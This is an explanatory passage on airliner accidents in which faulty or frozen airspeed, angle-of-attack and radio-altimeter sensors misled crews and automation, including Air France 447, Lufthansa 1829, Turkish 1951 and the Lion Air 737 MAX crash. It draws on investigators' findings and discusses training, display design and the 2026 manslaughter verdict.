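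At 02:10:49 the aircraft was still recoverable. The nose was a little over 6 degrees up, the wings were under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The left-hand speed reading had been correct for 13 seconds. Two seconds later, the stall warning began, and the flying pilot responded with full thrust and more nose-up input. Air France's stall drill called for full thrust but also for reducing the angle of attack. Over the next minute, the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there.

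All three airspeed readings were correct again by about 02:11:06, a minute after the fault began. By then the angle of attack was already far too high, and the aircraft was near its peak altitude. From that point until impact, the main failure was that nobody recognised the stall.

Even after the correct speeds returned, the pilots had reason to distrust their instruments. The flying pilot's own speed display had been wrong until then, the flight director bars still indicated a climb, and pilots do not immediately trust a reading that has just been nonsense. In cloud at night, he could not rely on his sense of motion instead. At 02:12:02 he said that he had no more displays, and his colleague agreed that they had no valid indications. By then the stall had caused the airspeed readings to fail again, but the attitude display and the altimeter were still working.

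### Thirteen other flights

The BEA studied 13 similar losses of valid airspeed readings in cruise on A330s and the closely related A340s, from five airlines. All happened in cloud near strong storms, between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. The lowest recorded speeds were under 100 knots, and the longest continuous loss lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Flight 447.

All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which they can fly safely. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But no recording or crew report showed a crew following the procedure for unreliable airspeed. No crew set the 5-degree pitch it called for, and the flight directors came back on their own, which suggests that nobody had switched them off.

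The crews held a normal cruising attitude or descended. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. It was genuine each time, because turbulence at cruising speed could easily use up the small margin, and only one warning followed a distinct movement of the controls. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Two of them thought the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and the other two considered the speeds plainly wrong, not "unreliable".

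The automation could also operate on bad data. Crews re-engaged the autopilot during seven of the events. In two of these, they could do so because the measured speeds matched, but both speeds were wrong. The autopilot could therefore have moved the controls by the wrong amount for the true speed. On two flights, the autothrust never disconnected, and engine fan speed swung between 48% and 100%.

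The study suggests that losing airspeed in cruise was survivable for ordinary crews with a poor grasp of what had happened, as long as they left the aircraft roughly where it was. It cannot show how safe that was. If one such event in ten ended in a crash, 13 in a row without one would still happen about a quarter of the time:

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

The recordings were also incomplete, and BEA left out several known events for lack of information.

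One omitted case resembled Flight 447. On 12 November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the angle of attack 10 degrees, and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing hard forward. The g-force on board went from nearly 2 g to slightly below zero, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The Flight 447 crew's initial reaction was therefore not unique, although their response to the continuous stall warning differed sharply.

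BEA separately compared the accounts of 17 crews who had met similar conditions, two of whose flights were also among the 13. The crews found the situation hard to analyse and seldom turned to the procedure. Some said that the number of warnings made it difficult to choose a procedure. Others saw no need for one titled "unreliable airspeed" when they had no doubt that the speeds were false. Some crews put pitch and thrust first, and so followed the core of the procedure even if they had not opened it. Most relevant to Flight 447, the crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many thought it inconsistent with the situation.

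The pilots had some reason to distrust the stall warning. An Airbus bulletin of June 2004 listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of erroneous speeds. Some faults might cause one, but icing on the A330 made the warning less likely to sound.

Pilots had also made this misreading before the A330 existed. In December 1974, a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 left New York with its pitot heaters off, and ice made the indicated speed rise as the aircraft climbed. The crew mistook the stall warning for the shaking caused by excessive speed and tried to slow down, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. US investigators then asked the FAA to stress that pilots should use pitch attitude when the speed instruments are unreliable.

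### A procedure that justified the probes

Pilots and regulators had known for years that pitot tubes on the A330 could ice up. In 2001 the French regulator, the DGAC, ordered airlines to replace the original Goodrich probes with either a newer Goodrich model or the Thales AA. In September 2007, Airbus recommended another Thales probe, the BA, as better in heavy rain and severe icing. Airbus revised that recommendation in November 2008 and removed the mention of icing. Three months later, Thales compared the AA and BA in extreme icing, and the BA did better in the conditions the company could test.

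Airbus counted 17 temporary pitot probe blockages on its long-range fleet between 2003 and 2008, nine of them in 2008, and could not explain the rise. The airline Air Caraïbes replaced its AA probes after two incidents and wrote to the DGAC, which asked EASA whether it would make the replacement compulsory. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, EASA replied that the situation did not require a compulsory change.

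Airbus classed a sudden loss of several airspeeds as "major", less serious than "critical" or "catastrophic", on the grounds that crews were trained in a procedure for it. After each incident, Airbus checked whether the systems had operated as designed, found that they had, and kept the classification. BEA later studied what the crews had done and found no sign that any had used the procedure. The crews had apparently come through these incidents without the procedure that was supposed to make them a separate safeguard against iced probes.

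All three pilots on Flight 447 had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year's training. In Air France's exercise, all three airspeed readings were wrong by similar amounts, so no alert appeared, and the crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. The exercise tested cross-checking well, but it took place below 10,000 feet, pilots told the BEA that they expected the failure, and the drill they practised was different from the one needed above 35,000 feet with the autopilot disconnected and alarms sounding. Stall training also took place at low altitude, and pilots did not repeat it when they moved to the A330. Simulators could not reproduce a full stall because they had no flight data for one.

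Air France had also split Airbus's procedure in two. Crews were to perform an emergency drill from memory only if they judged that the false speed endangered the flight. That drill included switching off the automation. Otherwise, they went straight to a checklist that omitted the reminder to switch it off. A crew in level cruise could reasonably choose the checklist, and then the flight director bars would come back.

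### Recommendations and the courts

The BEA described the accident as a succession of events that began with inconsistent airspeed readings, followed by control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The crew then failed to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the appropriate procedure, corrected the climb too late and too little, and never diagnosed the stall. The BEA's 41 recommendations included some on training, simulators, the relief of captains, cockpit design, feedback from incidents and the oversight of airlines. Its analysis of cockpit design examined the alert messages, flight directors and stall warning together.

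After the crash, airlines replaced the airspeed sensors on similar fleets and strengthened pilot training, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026). LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, an Associated Press report, adds that regulators changed the rules for these sensors. New sensors make the shared fault rarer, and better training prepares crews for future faults whatever their cause, but neither by itself changes what a pilot sees when two wrong airspeed readings agree.

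The criminal case was about how much of the crash to attribute to the crew and how much to the companies. Prosecutors accused Air France of failing to train pilots for iced probes despite the known risk, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines and ensure such training. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. As CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* explains, a conviction required proof of negligence and of how it led to the deaths.

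On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the verdict, convicted both companies of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible". The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen".

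The 13 flights BEA studied support part of this. If crew after crew failed to use the procedure, the weakness lay more in the training and the safety case than in three individuals. The same flights make the word "solely" harder to justify, because those crews kept their aircraft flying even though their speed readings were wrong for at least as long as Flight 447's. Both companies denied criminal liability and said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

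## Faulty sensors that outvoted or bypassed good ones (2008–2014)

On Flight 447, ice blocked every pitot tube, so the aircraft had no working airspeed sensor. Three other airliners still had a working sensor, but the automation did not use it. On an XL Airways A320 in 2008 and a Lufthansa A321 in 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze in almost the same position, and the flight control computers relied on the frozen pair. On a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 in 2009, the automatic throttle took its height from a faulty radio altimeter although a second one was giving the correct height. The Lufthansa flight landed safely, but 16 people died on the other two.

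### XL Airways 888T

The A320 family has the same kind of stall protection as the A330. Its computers also use the angle of attack to calculate the limit speeds marked on the pilots' speed tapes.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France. BEA's *Information Sheet I* describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return from XL Airways Germany to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack vanes. Water got into two of them and froze in cruise. They stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to Albright (2016), a case study that reprints the French investigators' findings. Both angles were normal for cruise, so nothing looked wrong at the time.

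One planned check was to slow the aircraft with its flaps and landing gear out until the stall protection activated. The manufacturer's manual called for doing this at 14,000 feet. The crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet during the approach and let the speed fall while they waited for the protection.

The frozen vanes had made the limit speeds useless. In steady flight, lift equals weight, and lift grows with the square of the speed and roughly in proportion to the angle of attack. A computer can therefore estimate the speed at which the wing would reach its limit:

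limit speed = current speed × √(current angle ÷ limit angle)

Both angles are counted from the angle at which the wing gives no lift. If the reading of the current angle is frozen, the square root never changes, and the limit speed becomes a fixed fraction of the current speed. If that fraction is 70%, the tape shows a limit of 126 knots when the plane is flying at 180 knots, and 70 knots when it is flying at 100. The investigators found exactly this proportionality. However much the crew slowed down, the displayed limit stayed below their speed.

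The printed check programme gave the crew an independent list of minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight, but nobody read the speeds out. The aircraft slowed through its minimum of 107 knots, and the stall warning sounded seven seconds later, at 99 knots. The investigators concluded from the warning that the third vane was working at that moment.

The crew had not noticed an earlier sign of the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. When the two results drifted apart, the message CHECK GW, for gross weight, appeared on the small screen that pilots use to type in data. The comparison had detected the fault, but the message indicated a weight problem.

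The captain responded to the stall warning with full thrust, as pilots were then trained to do. By then the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. The flight controls then reverted to a mode without automatic trim, and nobody acted on the message to trim by hand. The thrust and the stabiliser together raised the nose to 57 degrees. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators found that the crew did not know the vanes were blocked, and also cited the crew's lack of training for such flights.

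### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, an A321 climbed out of Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau's *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) states that angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 19,500 feet, eight minutes after take-off. The computed angle of attack stayed at about 4.5 degrees for the next hour and a half. The manufacturer later examined all three vanes and found no dirt or damage to explain the freezing.

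The frozen angle was almost the same as on the XL Airways flight, where it was too low for the aircraft's real condition and the protection did not act. Here it exceeded the angle that triggers the protection, which falls as the Mach number rises and was 4.2 degrees at Mach 0.675. The autopilot tolerated an excess of up to one degree, so the protection did not act while it was engaged. The captain noticed the protection band on the speed tape rising unusually fast, and the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose slightly. The protection immediately pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick back up to three-quarters of the way, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

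The computers compared each vane with the average of all three and rejected one that strayed too far. When two vanes are frozen at the same angle, the good vane is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it crosses the threshold first. For example, if the frozen vanes read 4.5 degrees and the good vane reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, so the frozen vanes are each one degree off and the good vane is two degrees off. On the Lufthansa flight, the good vane crossed the threshold a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

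That rejection did not cause the dive, because the good vane had no influence on the protection even before the computers rejected it. As long as vanes 1 and 2 passed the test, the computers based the protection on those two alone and used the third only for comparison.

The captain took over and pulled his sidestick fully back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower. With the protection active, the sidestick no longer works in the usual way and instead sets a target angle of attack. Releasing it asks for the triggering angle, and pulling fully back asks for a higher maximum, 5.8 degrees when the dive began. In simplified form:

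target angle = triggering angle + stick position × (maximum angle − triggering angle)

In this formula, the stick position runs from 0 to 1. The aircraft holds its attitude when the target equals the measured angle, which was stuck at 4.5 degrees. At first this took only about a fifth of the stick's travel, because (4.5 − 4.2) ÷ (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19. Both limits fell as the Mach number rose, so the captain later had to hold about two-thirds back stick at Mach 0.79. The formula leaves out the aircraft's own motion, so it cannot reproduce the first seconds of the dive. If the maximum had dropped below 4.5 degrees, even full back stick might not have stopped the descent, a risk Airbus later warned airlines about.

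Holding the aircraft level was not a cure. The crew found one with help from the ground.

| Time | What the crew or engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After levelling off | Crew checked airspeed against pitch and thrust and searched the handbook | Airspeed was right, and no procedure fitted |
| After levelling off | Crew reset two flight computers, one after the other | No change |
| 08:11 | The aircraft automatically sent the three vanes' angles to the airline's engineers | |
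| 08:36 | Crew switched off air data unit 3 | No change, so they switched it back on |
| 08:52 | Engineers wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen | |
| 08:57 | Engineers suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough | |
| 08:59 | Crew switched off unit 2 | Protection ended, trim and autopilot worked again |

Each air data unit sends the computers the angle from its own vane. Switching off unit 3 could not help, because the computers had already rejected it. Switching off unit 2 left only one accepted unit, which forced the flight controls into alternate law, where the protection does not operate. The crew used the last hour of the flight to prepare for the landing.

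A fault message had named vane 3, the one that worked, and the engineers at first suggested switching off unit 3 if the vane angles supported it. The individual angle readings led them to the faulty pair instead. These could also have shown the crew that two vanes had not moved while the nose swung from 4.5 degrees up to 3.5 degrees down, but the readings were on a maintenance page that pilots had no reason to open in a dive.

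In December 2014 Airbus told crews who met an unwanted activation to switch off two of the three air data units. Airbus explains in its safety magazine that this forces alternate law. The crew may lose at least one good unit but does not have to work out which vanes have frozen. European regulators made the procedure mandatory within a day, and EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), an emergency directive, extended it to the A330 and A340. Airbus counts the Lufthansa event as the only one of its kind in more than 300 million flight hours with that design of vane cover. The US Department of Transportation later required new flight control computers on the A320 family, with software better able to detect several blocked vanes.

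### Turkish Airlines 1951

The Boeing 737-800 has two radio altimeters, and its autothrottle, which sets engine power to hold a chosen speed, uses the left one. On 25 February 2009, the left altimeter read −8 feet while Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was descending towards Amsterdam. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had signalled a fault, but the left altimeter classed −8 feet as a valid reading. The investigators never found the cause of the false reading.

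During an automatic landing, the autothrottle closes the throttles just above the runway, in a mode called "retard flare". Four conditions must hold:

1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps are out more than 12.5 degrees.
3. The autothrottle is controlling speed.
4. The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or moving towards one.

The false height met the first condition throughout the approach, and the aircraft's normal configuration met the next two. At 2,000 feet, only the selected altitude kept the throttles from closing. When the crew commanded a descent, they met the fourth condition, and the throttles closed about 2,000 feet early.

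The pilots wanted idle power at that moment. Controllers had brought the aircraft onto the final approach above the normal glide path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. Both pilots' screens showed RETARD. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009), a human factors researcher whom the board commissioned to study the crew's actions, points out that the 737 uses this label for two modes. In one, the autothrottle lets pilots push the throttles forward and guards against low speed. In the other, it does neither of these things and pulls the throttles back. Dekker calculates that for 70 seconds the automation did what the crew would have expected.

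The right-hand autopilot, meanwhile, used the right-hand altimeter and kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose as the speed fell. The aircraft dropped below its selected speed of 144 knots at 750 feet, while the crew were finishing the landing checklist. The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took control, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back. Full power came nine seconds after the warning, too late to prevent the crash. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

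The crew had seen the fault, since the captain's display showed −8 feet while the first officer's showed the true height. The false height also set off four landing gear warnings, and the captain said "radio altimeter" after the first. A third pilot, who was observing, mentioned a radio altimeter failure about 50 seconds before the speed became critical. No manual available to the pilots stated that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, even with the right autopilot flying. Boeing's guide for maintenance staff and pilots preparing a flight warned against using the autothrottle for landing with a failed radio altimeter, but it applied only before departure. After the accident, Boeing argued that an in-flight checklist needs a readily identifiable failure, with an alert or fault flag, and this fault had neither.

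Dekker suggests that the crew may have chosen the right autopilot to isolate the automation from the bad altimeter. That seems doubtful, because Turkish Airlines normally used the right autopilot when the first officer was flying, and this crew had tried to engage the left one as well shortly before the descent. Dekker's wider argument, which doesn't depend on this suggestion, is that the pilots had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down, and people are poor at noticing things that don't happen.

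The Dutch Safety Board put more weight on procedure. The airline required crews to abandon an approach if they had not finished their preparations by 1,000 feet, but this crew continued. Going around at that point would very probably have prevented the crash, because the speed was still above its target. Both airspeed displays also remained correct until the crash. But the 1,000-foot rule is not about altimeters, and a crew that had finished its checklist early could have had the same fault. Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004 and concluded from simulator tests that pilots would have enough warning to recover.

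### One number, one source, an alert or all the readings

Designers can show redundant sensors to a crew in four main ways, and each has a good argument behind it.

The computers combine the sensor readings into one value. This gives pilots less to look at, partly cancels small errors, and means a single failure need not interrupt the flight. After faulty angle-of-attack data upset an A330 off Western Australia in 2008, Airbus revised its software. *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, from the Australian accident investigators (ATSB), explains that the new version averages vanes 1 and 2, checks all three for consistency, and rejects a unit whose angle keeps swinging. With a merged value, however, the crew sees a smooth result whether or not the readings agree. The XL Airways pilots saw limit speeds with no sign that one vane contradicted the other two.

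In a chosen-source design, each display or computer uses one named sensor. This keeps a fault on one side of the cockpit, so the crew can find it by comparing the two pilots' instruments and then switch away from the bad source. The design works only if the crew knows which sensor each system uses. The Turkish Airlines crew had a correct height on one display but could not tell that the autothrottle was using the other height reading.

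A disagreement alert shows the crew a message only when readings conflict, so it adds little work on a normal flight and can point to a checklist. Such an alert can easily be missing, as on most early 737 MAXs, where Boeing failed to provide a working one. It cannot detect sensors that agree on a wrong value, and it may come late. A vane that freezes at a normal cruise angle matches the others until the aircraft changes speed or attitude, which is when the crew has least time. An alert that identifies the outlier can also name the wrong sensor, as the Lufthansa message did. A message that said only that the readings disagreed would have been safer.

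Pilots who are shown each sensor's raw value can notice things the designers did not plan for, such as two vanes that never move. They also have to decide which reading is right, perhaps in cloud with alarms sounding. Lufthansa's engineers, who had the figures and were not flying the aircraft, took 41 minutes to send the likely answer. In the XL Airways report, the French investigators stated that the angle of attack is "not a piloting parameter". Albright calls this a strange philosophy for an aircraft that relies so heavily on angle of attack.

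These approaches can be combined. The computers could fly on a merged value while an alert warns the crew of a conflict and one key brings up the raw readings. Some newer aircraft also count a calculated estimate as an extra vote. The crew of the Turkish Airlines flight already knew that the two heights disagreed, which suggests that the display could also list the systems still using the suspect sensor.

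The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators test an audible low-speed warning. The warning would not identify the faulty altimeter, but it would sound when the speed fell too low, whatever the cause, as long as the airspeed reading was correct.

### Experiments and certification rules

Little experimental evidence shows which display helps pilots most. The closest studies concern a computer aid for icing. Ice can affect either the wing or the tail, and the two require opposite control movements.

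In 2001 the human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display showing what to do about it. Both displays improved performance when they were correct, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, and wrong instructions hurt performance more than wrong ice locations.

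Sarter and John McGuirl then tested a display of the aid's uncertainty in a study published in 2006. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls and more often reversed a first response that was not working.

These results favour showing pilots the state of the system, with its uncertainty, over showing only a recommendation. They are weaker evidence about redundant sensors, because neither experiment showed pilots two conflicting readings or the source of a value, and both measured how pilots handled the aircraft, not how quickly they found a faulty sensor. Raw values alone may not be enough either, since pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator studies missed failures that correct instruments were showing.

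Certification rules leave much of the choice to designers. Rule 25.1322, in both the American and European standards for large aircraft, requires alerts that let the crew identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do, and that remain noticeable and understandable when several appear together. Rule 25.1302 requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene. One label for two throttle modes would be hard to defend under this rule, but it came into force after the 737-800 had entered service. Neither rule requires a disagreement alert for every set of redundant sensors.

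When several alerts appear together, they can hide an important one. The ATSB investigated a flight on which blocked drain holes in the pitot probes produced wrong airspeeds in all three systems at various times during take-off and climb. The crew did not notice the errors, but the computers detected them and generated an alert to compare the three speeds. Other messages initially pushed that alert off the screen because there was too little room.

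## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018 and 2019)

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that Lion Air had flown for less than three months. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. One crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening as Flight 043 and landed safely. The next morning another crew took off in it as Flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea after eleven minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar false reading preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another MAX 8, near Addis Ababa, which killed all 157 people. Both aircraft had a working sensor on the other side of the nose, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down, used only the faulty one.

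### A sensor that passed its tests

The sensor that the engineer removed had a circuit that broke when it was cold, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The aircraft's computers detected the bad signal and replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's screen with warning flags. The replacement sensor had sound wiring and sent a steady signal, so the computers treated its angle as valid.

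The replacement sensor had come off another 737 in 2017, and Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had overhauled it. Each sensor contains two resolvers, which convert the vane's rotation into electrical signals. They feed different computers, but the shop calibrated both with the same measuring instrument. That instrument had a switch for "relative" mode, which subtracts a fixed offset from every reading. Investigators left the switch in that position while calibrating another sensor, and both resolvers ended up with the same 25-degree error. The sensor still passed the shop's final tests because they used the same instrument with the same offset. KNKT treats this as a possible explanation. The search teams identified no part of the accident sensor in the wreckage.

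The engineer in Denpasar had another chance to find the error. After fitting a sensor, he had to move the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and read the angle on a computer. Investigators later tried this on another MAX, using a sensor with an error of about 33 degrees. In the middle position the computer displayed −31.9 degrees, and any reading outside ±5 degrees was a failure. The check would have caught the 21-degree error too. The engineer did not write down his readings, and the photographs of the computer's display that he gave investigators were from a different aircraft.

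### One angle, several alarms

The false angle reached the cockpit by several routes.

| Where the angle went | Effect of the false value | What the crew noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | Warned of a stall from lift-off | Shaking control columns, minimum speed marked far too high |
| Corrections to air pressure | Distorted the captain's speed and altitude | Captain's readings 10 to 15 knots and 200 to 500 feet below the first officer's |
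| Control feel | Changed the forces on the control column | A light labelled FEEL DIFF PRESS |
| MCAS | Repeatedly trimmed the nose down | Turning trim wheels, a heavier control column |

Speed and altitude readings are corrected for the angle of attack because air flows around the fuselage differently at different angles, which changes the pressure at the static ports. If the measured angle is wrong, the correction is wrong too. On Flight 610, the resulting differences between the two pilots' readings were far smaller than on the Birgenair 757, but large enough to trigger messages that their airspeeds and altitudes disagreed.

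MCAS acted through the stabiliser at the tail, which pilots adjust, or trim, with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling. Boeing added MCAS to improve how the MAX handled at high angles of attack when a pilot was flying it by hand. In the version on the Lion Air aircraft, it worked as follows:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS activated when the angle from one sensor exceeded a threshold.
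2. It moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
3. If a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped and reset.
4. If the angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

Lowering the nose normally cures a high angle of attack and ends the sequence. With this sensor it could not, because

measured angle = true angle + 21°

At one point on Flight 610, the right sensor recorded −3 degrees and the left one 18. No ordinary manoeuvre would have brought the left reading down to normal.

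On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

### What the crew of Flight 610 could compare

The 80-knot check on the runway did not reveal a problem because the captain's display showed 79 knots and the first officer's showed 81. But the flight directors already disagreed, with the captain's bars indicating a nose position of 1 degree down and the first officer's 13 degrees up. Seconds later, as the nose wheel lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, and the first officer called out the airspeed and altitude disagreements.

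The crew had several independent sources of information. The first officer's instruments were correct, and the standby instrument had its own pitot tube. The attitude and engine power readings and the radar ground speed did not depend on the angle-of-attack measurement. Two and a half minutes into the flight, an automated voice warned of low airspeed in the same second that the controller gave the ground speed as 322 knots. An aircraft at that speed isn't about to stall unless it is maneuvering hard, so this comparison was enough to discredit the warning, but it didn't show what had caused it.

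The first officer also asked the controller for the altitude and was told 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 feet and his own showed 1,040. As on Aeroperu 603, the controller's figure came from the aircraft's transponder. Pilots and investigators who re-enacted the flight in a Boeing simulator that December noted that the crew and controller probably did not realise this. Some suggested that controllers should answer such requests with "your aircraft is reporting" and the altitude.

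The captain called for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, which meant setting a fixed pitch and power. The first officer could not find the checklist at first and began reading it almost four minutes later. It listed attitude, engine power, ground speed and radio altitude as reliable, and the stall warning as possibly false. The next step was to compare all three airspeed indicators once the aircraft was "in trim and stabilized". MCAS was moving the stabiliser about four times a minute, which made that condition almost impossible to meet.

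The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees gave the most direct evidence, because they turn whenever the stabiliser moves. But another function, the Speed Trim System, also turns them during a normal climb, so a turning wheel is not alarming in itself. A pilot had to notice that the wheel was turning the wrong way, for too long, and again after each correction.

The captain noticed the pull on the controls. Between the final flap retraction and the moment he gave up control, MCAS activated 21 times. The crew trimmed back each time, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's transcript of the handover contains no mention of the trim he had been countering.

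| MCAS starts (UTC) | Nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 5.4 units, falling to 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | About 0.3 |

The scale ends at 0, which is fully nose-down. The first officer pulled with up to 93 pounds of force, but he trimmed for only 10 seconds against 23 seconds of MCAS. Even 23 seconds of trim would not have fully countered MCAS, because the pilots' switches work more slowly when the flaps are up. Elsewhere in the recording, 8 seconds of MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.0 units and 8 seconds of the pilots' trim recovered only about 1.6, so a pilot had to hold the switch for about 10 seconds to undo 8 seconds of MCAS. The aircraft dived, and the recording ended at 23:31:54.

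### Why the symptoms pointed in different directions

Neither the aircraft's flight manual nor the crew's training described MCAS. The system first activated two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully retracted. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and MCAS, which cannot work with the flaps extended, stopped. For nearly three minutes the crew had a flyable aircraft, although the stall warning continued. The flaps were then retracted, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS reactivated as soon as they were fully in. A crew that knew MCAS depended on the flap position could have left them extended.

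The alarms also pointed to different checklists. The speed and altitude disagreements suggested a fault in the air data, and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light suggested a fault in the control forces. The trim movements called for the runaway stabiliser checklist, which nobody on Flight 610 opened. That checklist described trim that moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it and started again a few seconds later.

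An AOA DISAGREE message might have connected them. The MAX was supposed to display it when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, as the Lion Air sensors did throughout the flight. But the software that Boeing received from its supplier activated the alert only if the airline had also bought an optional angle display. About 20% of airlines had bought it, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, but judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to correct the software in 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing review board also concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, though the company brought the correction forward.

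Boeing argued that pilots fly by airspeed, attitude, altitude and engine power, and that the AOA DISAGREE alert only adds information. Boeing's checklist for the alert contained no action for the crew, only a warning that speed and altitude might be wrong. The alert would also have given the crew no information about the trim or MCAS, so it might not have saved Flight 610 once the aircraft was in the air.

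The AOA DISAGREE alert could have helped more on the ground the night before. KNKT found that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have led engineers to the fault. The repair instructions for the speed and altitude disagreements listed the angle-of-attack sensor fifth of six possible causes, and called for inspecting it visually, not measuring its angle. Without the alert, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed and released the aircraft. The aircraft was already recording both angle-of-attack sensors, but without the alert neither the engineers nor the pilots had a comparison of the two.

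### The flight the evening before

Flight 043 had the same false angle and the same shaking column from take-off to landing. When the flaps came up, MCAS began to trim the nose down. At about 10,000 feet, the crew used two switches labelled CUTOUT to turn off the motor that drives the stabiliser. At about 17,000 feet they switched it back on, and the nose-down trim returned. They switched the motor off again and turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

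The crew in effect ran an experiment when they switched the motor on again. They learned that the trouble came and went with the motor, so they could stop it without knowing about MCAS or the false angle reading.

They had also decided early which instruments to trust. According to KNKT's November 2018 preliminary report, the captain compared both main displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own display was wrong and gave control to the first officer.

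| | Flight 043 | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | First officer, with correct displays | Captain, with false displays, until the last minute |
| Additional person in the cockpit | Off-duty pilot in the observer's seat | Captain called for an engineer, who was not qualified on the MAX |
| Stabiliser motor | Switched off | Left on |
| Result | Landed at destination | Crashed |

The third pilot had no controls to hold and no radio calls to answer, so he was free to watch the trim wheel. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that he told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. Nobody can check this against a recording, because the voice recorder kept only about the last two hours of audio, which began long after Flight 043 had landed. His advice also can't fully explain why the two flights ended differently, since the captain of Flight 043 compared the displays with the standby instrument,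 a cross-check the two pilots of Flight 610 could also have made.

The crew of Flight 610 were in a worse position to work out what was wrong. The captain had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his schedule. While the captain kept correcting the trim, the first officer had to read the checklist and answer a controller who kept changing their heading. The captain's call for the engineer, about eight minutes into the flight, suggests he wanted someone with time to look for the cause.

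The crew of Flight 043 flew on to Jakarta for more than an hour with the stall warning active. In the log they reported the speed and altitude disagreements and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light, but not the stall warning or that they had used the cutout switches. The next crew therefore had no written account of the remedy, and they did not discuss the previous faults in their recorded preflight briefing.

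### Ethiopian 302

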